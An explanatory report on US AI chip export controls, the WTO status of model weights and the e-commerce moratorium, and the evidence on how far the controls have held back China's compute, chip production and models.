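Export law does little to prevent distillation, because the student model's developer never receives the teacher model's weights and BIS has traditionally not treated answers from a remote service as exports. Companies instead ban customers from certain countries, look for suspicious accounts and share information with one another. These measures don't stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware identifies as a harder problem. Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive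 but would also burden honest users.

### Goods, services and the World Trade Organization

Whether a file is a good or a service affects which international trade rules apply to it. The World Trade Organization has one main agreement for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and another for services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article XI of the GATT generally forbids governments from restricting exports through licences, so an export licence for goods needs an exception. The GATS has no such general ban. Chips are clearly goods. If downloaded weights also count as goods, restricting their export is harder to justify than if they count as a service. Using a model over the internet looks more like a service, since the customer never receives the model.

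WTO members have not settled the question for electronic transmissions. They avoided part of it in 1998 by agreeing not to charge customs duties on these transmissions, a promise known as the e-commerce moratorium. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that members never agreed what the moratorium covered. A narrow interpretation exempted only the transmission, so a government could still charge duties on the film or program it carried. A broad interpretation, supported by the EU and Japan among others, exempted everything sent electronically.

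The moratorium expired in March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to renew it. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey wanted two years. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the office of the US trade representative blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an agreement that 164 members supported. Jose's account shows that the two countries objected to the length of the extension, not to having one. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. A WTO meeting in October also ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

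From 8 May, 23 members promised not to charge such duties on one another, and 67 are preparing to apply a wider agreement on electronic commerce that includes a permanent ban. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the head of the WTO for formally accepting the agreement's deposit, while the EU defended her right to do so.

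Even without the moratorium, a duty on model weights would be difficult to collect. To charge 10% on a downloaded model that Meta gives away, for example, Indonesia's customs service would have to put a value on the file and decide whether it came from the country where the developers worked or the one where the chips ran. Indonesia created a tariff category for digital goods in 2018 but set the rate at zero, and it has since agreed with the United States to abolish the category. The moratorium never covered export licences, so its expiry does not change what BIS may do.

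Governments defend export controls under similar security exceptions in the GATT and the GATS. Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war, an emergency in international relations or the supply of a foreign military. The United States argues that each state decides for itself when the exception applies. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed and held that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling never took effect.

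China filed a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on it. Winning would bring China little if the United States could appeal in the same way. Winning could also weaken China's position, since Beijing justifies its rare earth licences on national security grounds.

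## What the controls have done to China's AI industry

American controls now cover advanced chips, the machines that make them and some rented computing power. Whether they seem to have held China back depends on which outcome is measured. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models seem to be only months behind. Chinese chipmakers have also taken much of Nvidia's market in China.

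### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because researchers count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 large machines and put China at about 15% of their combined performance and the United States at about 75%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. That estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but leaves out smuggled and rented ones.

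In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs and production records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States (*Geopolitics of AI*). The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that data on Chinese clusters give only a lower bound, because China discloses little about them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the computing power Chinese companies could use, wherever the chips were. The table gives its results in H100-equivalents.

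| Source of computing power | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers. The figure for lawful purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. The rental figure is the least reliable, because the author estimated the size of known Chinese projects abroad and then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones.

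A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the number of chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are wide enough that it could be partly luck.

Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an industry conference put the country's capacity at 788 billion billion 16-bit FLOP/s in June 2025, and that the market-research firm IDC expected 1,037 billion billion by December. The December figure equals about 1.05 million H100s, while ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. Owners of smuggled chips have reason not to report them, but even without those chips ChinaTalk's total is nearly 1.4 million, so at least one of the counts must be substantially wrong.

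### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output that year would equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's by this measure, and no more than 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's range of estimates.

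Epoch AI arrived at the figure by working out how much memory Huawei could obtain.

| Memory | Ascend chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

So about a third of the chips would depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot legally replace. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors. The total number of chips is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

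Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Measured by memory speed, which is important for inference, the share would be 3.2%.

Fabrication appears to be a smaller constraint than memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough to make very large numbers of Ascend chips. But SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and takes longer to make them. According to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

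Even so, Huawei has made enough chips for very large clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, these could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but the controls have not stopped China from building a cluster from its own chips that could train a model above California's threshold. It is less certain that engineers could keep that many Ascend chips working together for five weeks.

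### How fast Chinese chips are replacing imports

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan). Its market share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips and took 28%, followed by Alibaba with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu with 4% and Hygon with 3%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the combined share of Chinese makers above half.

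These shares are based on the number of chips, which is a poor guide to computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Ascend made in 2026 has the computing power of 0.59 H100s, so Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents. IDC did not specify which chips Nvidia shipped, so Nvidia could have supplied much less computing power than Huawei or much more. Its chips would come to about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, and 1.7 million if they were all smuggled B200s.

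IDC's number is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account. In August the company described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, The Standard reports. IDC may have counted smuggled chips or chips for other uses, but neither company has explained the difference.

IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by only about 5% from the first half of 2025. Chinese makers replaced the chips that Nvidia stopped supplying and added few more. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To keep its share of new supply, a country has to increase the capacity it adds each year at the same pace. Chinese chips may be improving quickly enough to make up some of the difference, but China could still fall further behind in total capacity even as domestic makers' share of its market rises.

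Chinese chips have made more progress in inference than in training. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them. Together they would have roughly the arithmetic speed of 80,000 H100s. The order is half the number of 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them.

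Price helps explain this pattern. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Huawei chip buys the same memory speed as a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip, but less than a third of the arithmetic speed. Huawei's software is also an obstacle, especially in training, where thousands of chips have to work in step. Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

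### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The performance gap between top American and Chinese models was 2.7 percentage points in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the data website *US vs China*.

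None of these figures isolates the effect of export controls. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, and although many of the best open models are Chinese, "open" and "Chinese" are not the same category. The British estimate covers only two models and one kind of skill. More importantly, nobody knows how large the gap would have been if Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have closed entirely without them.

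Factors other than the controls also affect the gap. Chinese developers can learn from published American research and can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. American companies may also hold back a finished model for safety or commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with the wider release of GPT-5.6. The gap between publicly available models is then smaller than the real one.

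A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers are doing better than their chips alone would predict. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the compute used for notable training runs had grown 4.1-fold a year, and better algorithms are commonly thought to add another threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. At this rate, a four-month lag means having 2.3 times less effective compute, and a seven-month lag means having 4.3 times less. Yet the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Distillation could explain part of the difference, and so could American companies' use of much of their capacity to serve customers, which leaves less for training.

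Model quality alone doesn't show how much the controls have affected China's AI industry. Running a benchmark takes only a few copies of a model, but a business may need to run thousands, so a chip shortage could leave a Chinese company with an excellent model that it cannot offer to many people. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A lack of chips may contribute to that gap, but so may low prices and the free distribution of models, so revenue is also weak evidence of the controls' effect.

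### What Chinese developers report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. Other Chinese technology leaders were also cautious about their chances of catching up, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

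The people who make such statements know how many chips they have, but they also have reasons to complain. A shortage excuses a weaker model and makes a strong one look more impressive. A developer may also hope to persuade Washington to relax the controls or Beijing to allow more imports. The V3.2 report is more persuasive than a general complaint because it admits a specific weakness and gives a technical cause that other researchers can examine.

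Huawei has the opposite incentive, since it wants customers to believe that it can supply them. Its admission of a shortage therefore deserves more weight than a buyer's complaint. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claimed without giving figures that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But he also said that Huawei had no plans for large exports because demand at home exceeded supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

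Companies' actions are better evidence of the quality of Chinese chips than their statements are. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much, and go without Nvidia's support, if Chinese chips met their needs.

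### Why the controls have not had a clean test

Chinese companies have never been fully cut off from American computing power. In the year before BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, they lawfully bought about 116,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips and 121,000 of the weaker A800s, by ChinaTalk's count. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the model's success is evidence of what a skilled team could do with chips bought through a gap in the rules, but little evidence of what the team could have done without them.

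Huawei also prepared for the restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory shortly before the December 2024 control on it. Huawei also had a stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. Many of the Ascend chips that people cite as proof of Chinese self-reliance therefore contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

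Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's computing power, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Chinese companies could also rent computing power overseas largely without restriction until 19 November 2026. Stockpiles, smuggling and rentals all make the controls look weaker than strictly enforced controls would be.

Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 and H200 explain part of Nvidia's decline in China. Those restrictions were partly a response to American controls and partly a product of China's older drive for self-sufficiency. Reversals in American policy make it even harder to attribute a change in China's industry to a particular rule.

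### The controls as a brake

Supporters of the controls argue that they limit how many large models China can train and how many people it can serve. The best evidence is that Huawei's difficulties closely match what the controls cover. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, and SMIC cannot buy the lithography machines it needs to make denser chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This implies that Huawei starts from less than 0.5% of Nvidia's output, far below Epoch AI's figure of nearly 4% for 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the Council's if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, with a 2026 gap of nearly 200-fold. Both sources support the conclusion that Huawei is far behind, but the larger gap leaves out chips that Huawei is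 making.

Sales of American chips could quickly give China much more computing power. The 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs that the Commerce Department approved would have provided about as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would provide more than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

One finding that would count against this view is a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory, at a cost and speed close to those of American companies. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. If each chip had half the speed of an H100, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, so it is large enough in theory.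 The claim would be strong evidence only if outsiders confirmed which chips Meituan used, where their parts came from and how good the model was.

If the model gap kept shrinking after the memory stockpile ran out and the limits on rentals took effect, that would also count against the controls, because it would suggest that a lack of computing power was not what held Chinese developers back. A fall in the price of smuggled Nvidia chips to the ordinary level would suggest the same, unless a new supply of licensed chips caused it.

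### The controls as a push towards Chinese chips

Opponents argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Jensen Huang called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Each large customer also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks this cycle of improvement is possible but still at an early stage.

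On this view, scarcity has also led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shift to Chinese hardware with the spread of efficient open-weight models, and reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. DeepSeek-V3, for example, saves computation by using only a small part of its weights for each token. But American companies also want to save computing power, and they can copy methods that Chinese developers publish. Efficiency gains therefore help China catch up only if American companies are slower to adopt them or have less use for them.

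The controls cost American firms money, though at present the loss may be smaller than the $50 billion market Huang describes. As long as shortages of memory and packaging limit how many chips Nvidia can make, it can sell other customers much of what it does not sell to China. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei became good enough to compete abroad.

The strongest evidence against this view so far is that Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs when Washington began to accept applications. They still wanted American chips after years of controls, so much of the switch to Huawei was probably reluctant. The view would also be weaker if Huawei's output fell once the foreign memory ran out, since that would mean the recent growth came more from stockpiles than from new Chinese capacity. Evidence that Beijing would have spent just as much on its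 chip industry without the controls would weaken it too.

Huawei's production in 2027 should therefore be a better measure of the controls' effect than its market share has been. If Huawei makes well over a million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory that year, a year earlier than Epoch AI projects, the controls will have delayed China's chip production less than their supporters expect. If output drops sharply, Chinese developers will have fewer chips at home just as renting them abroad becomes harder.
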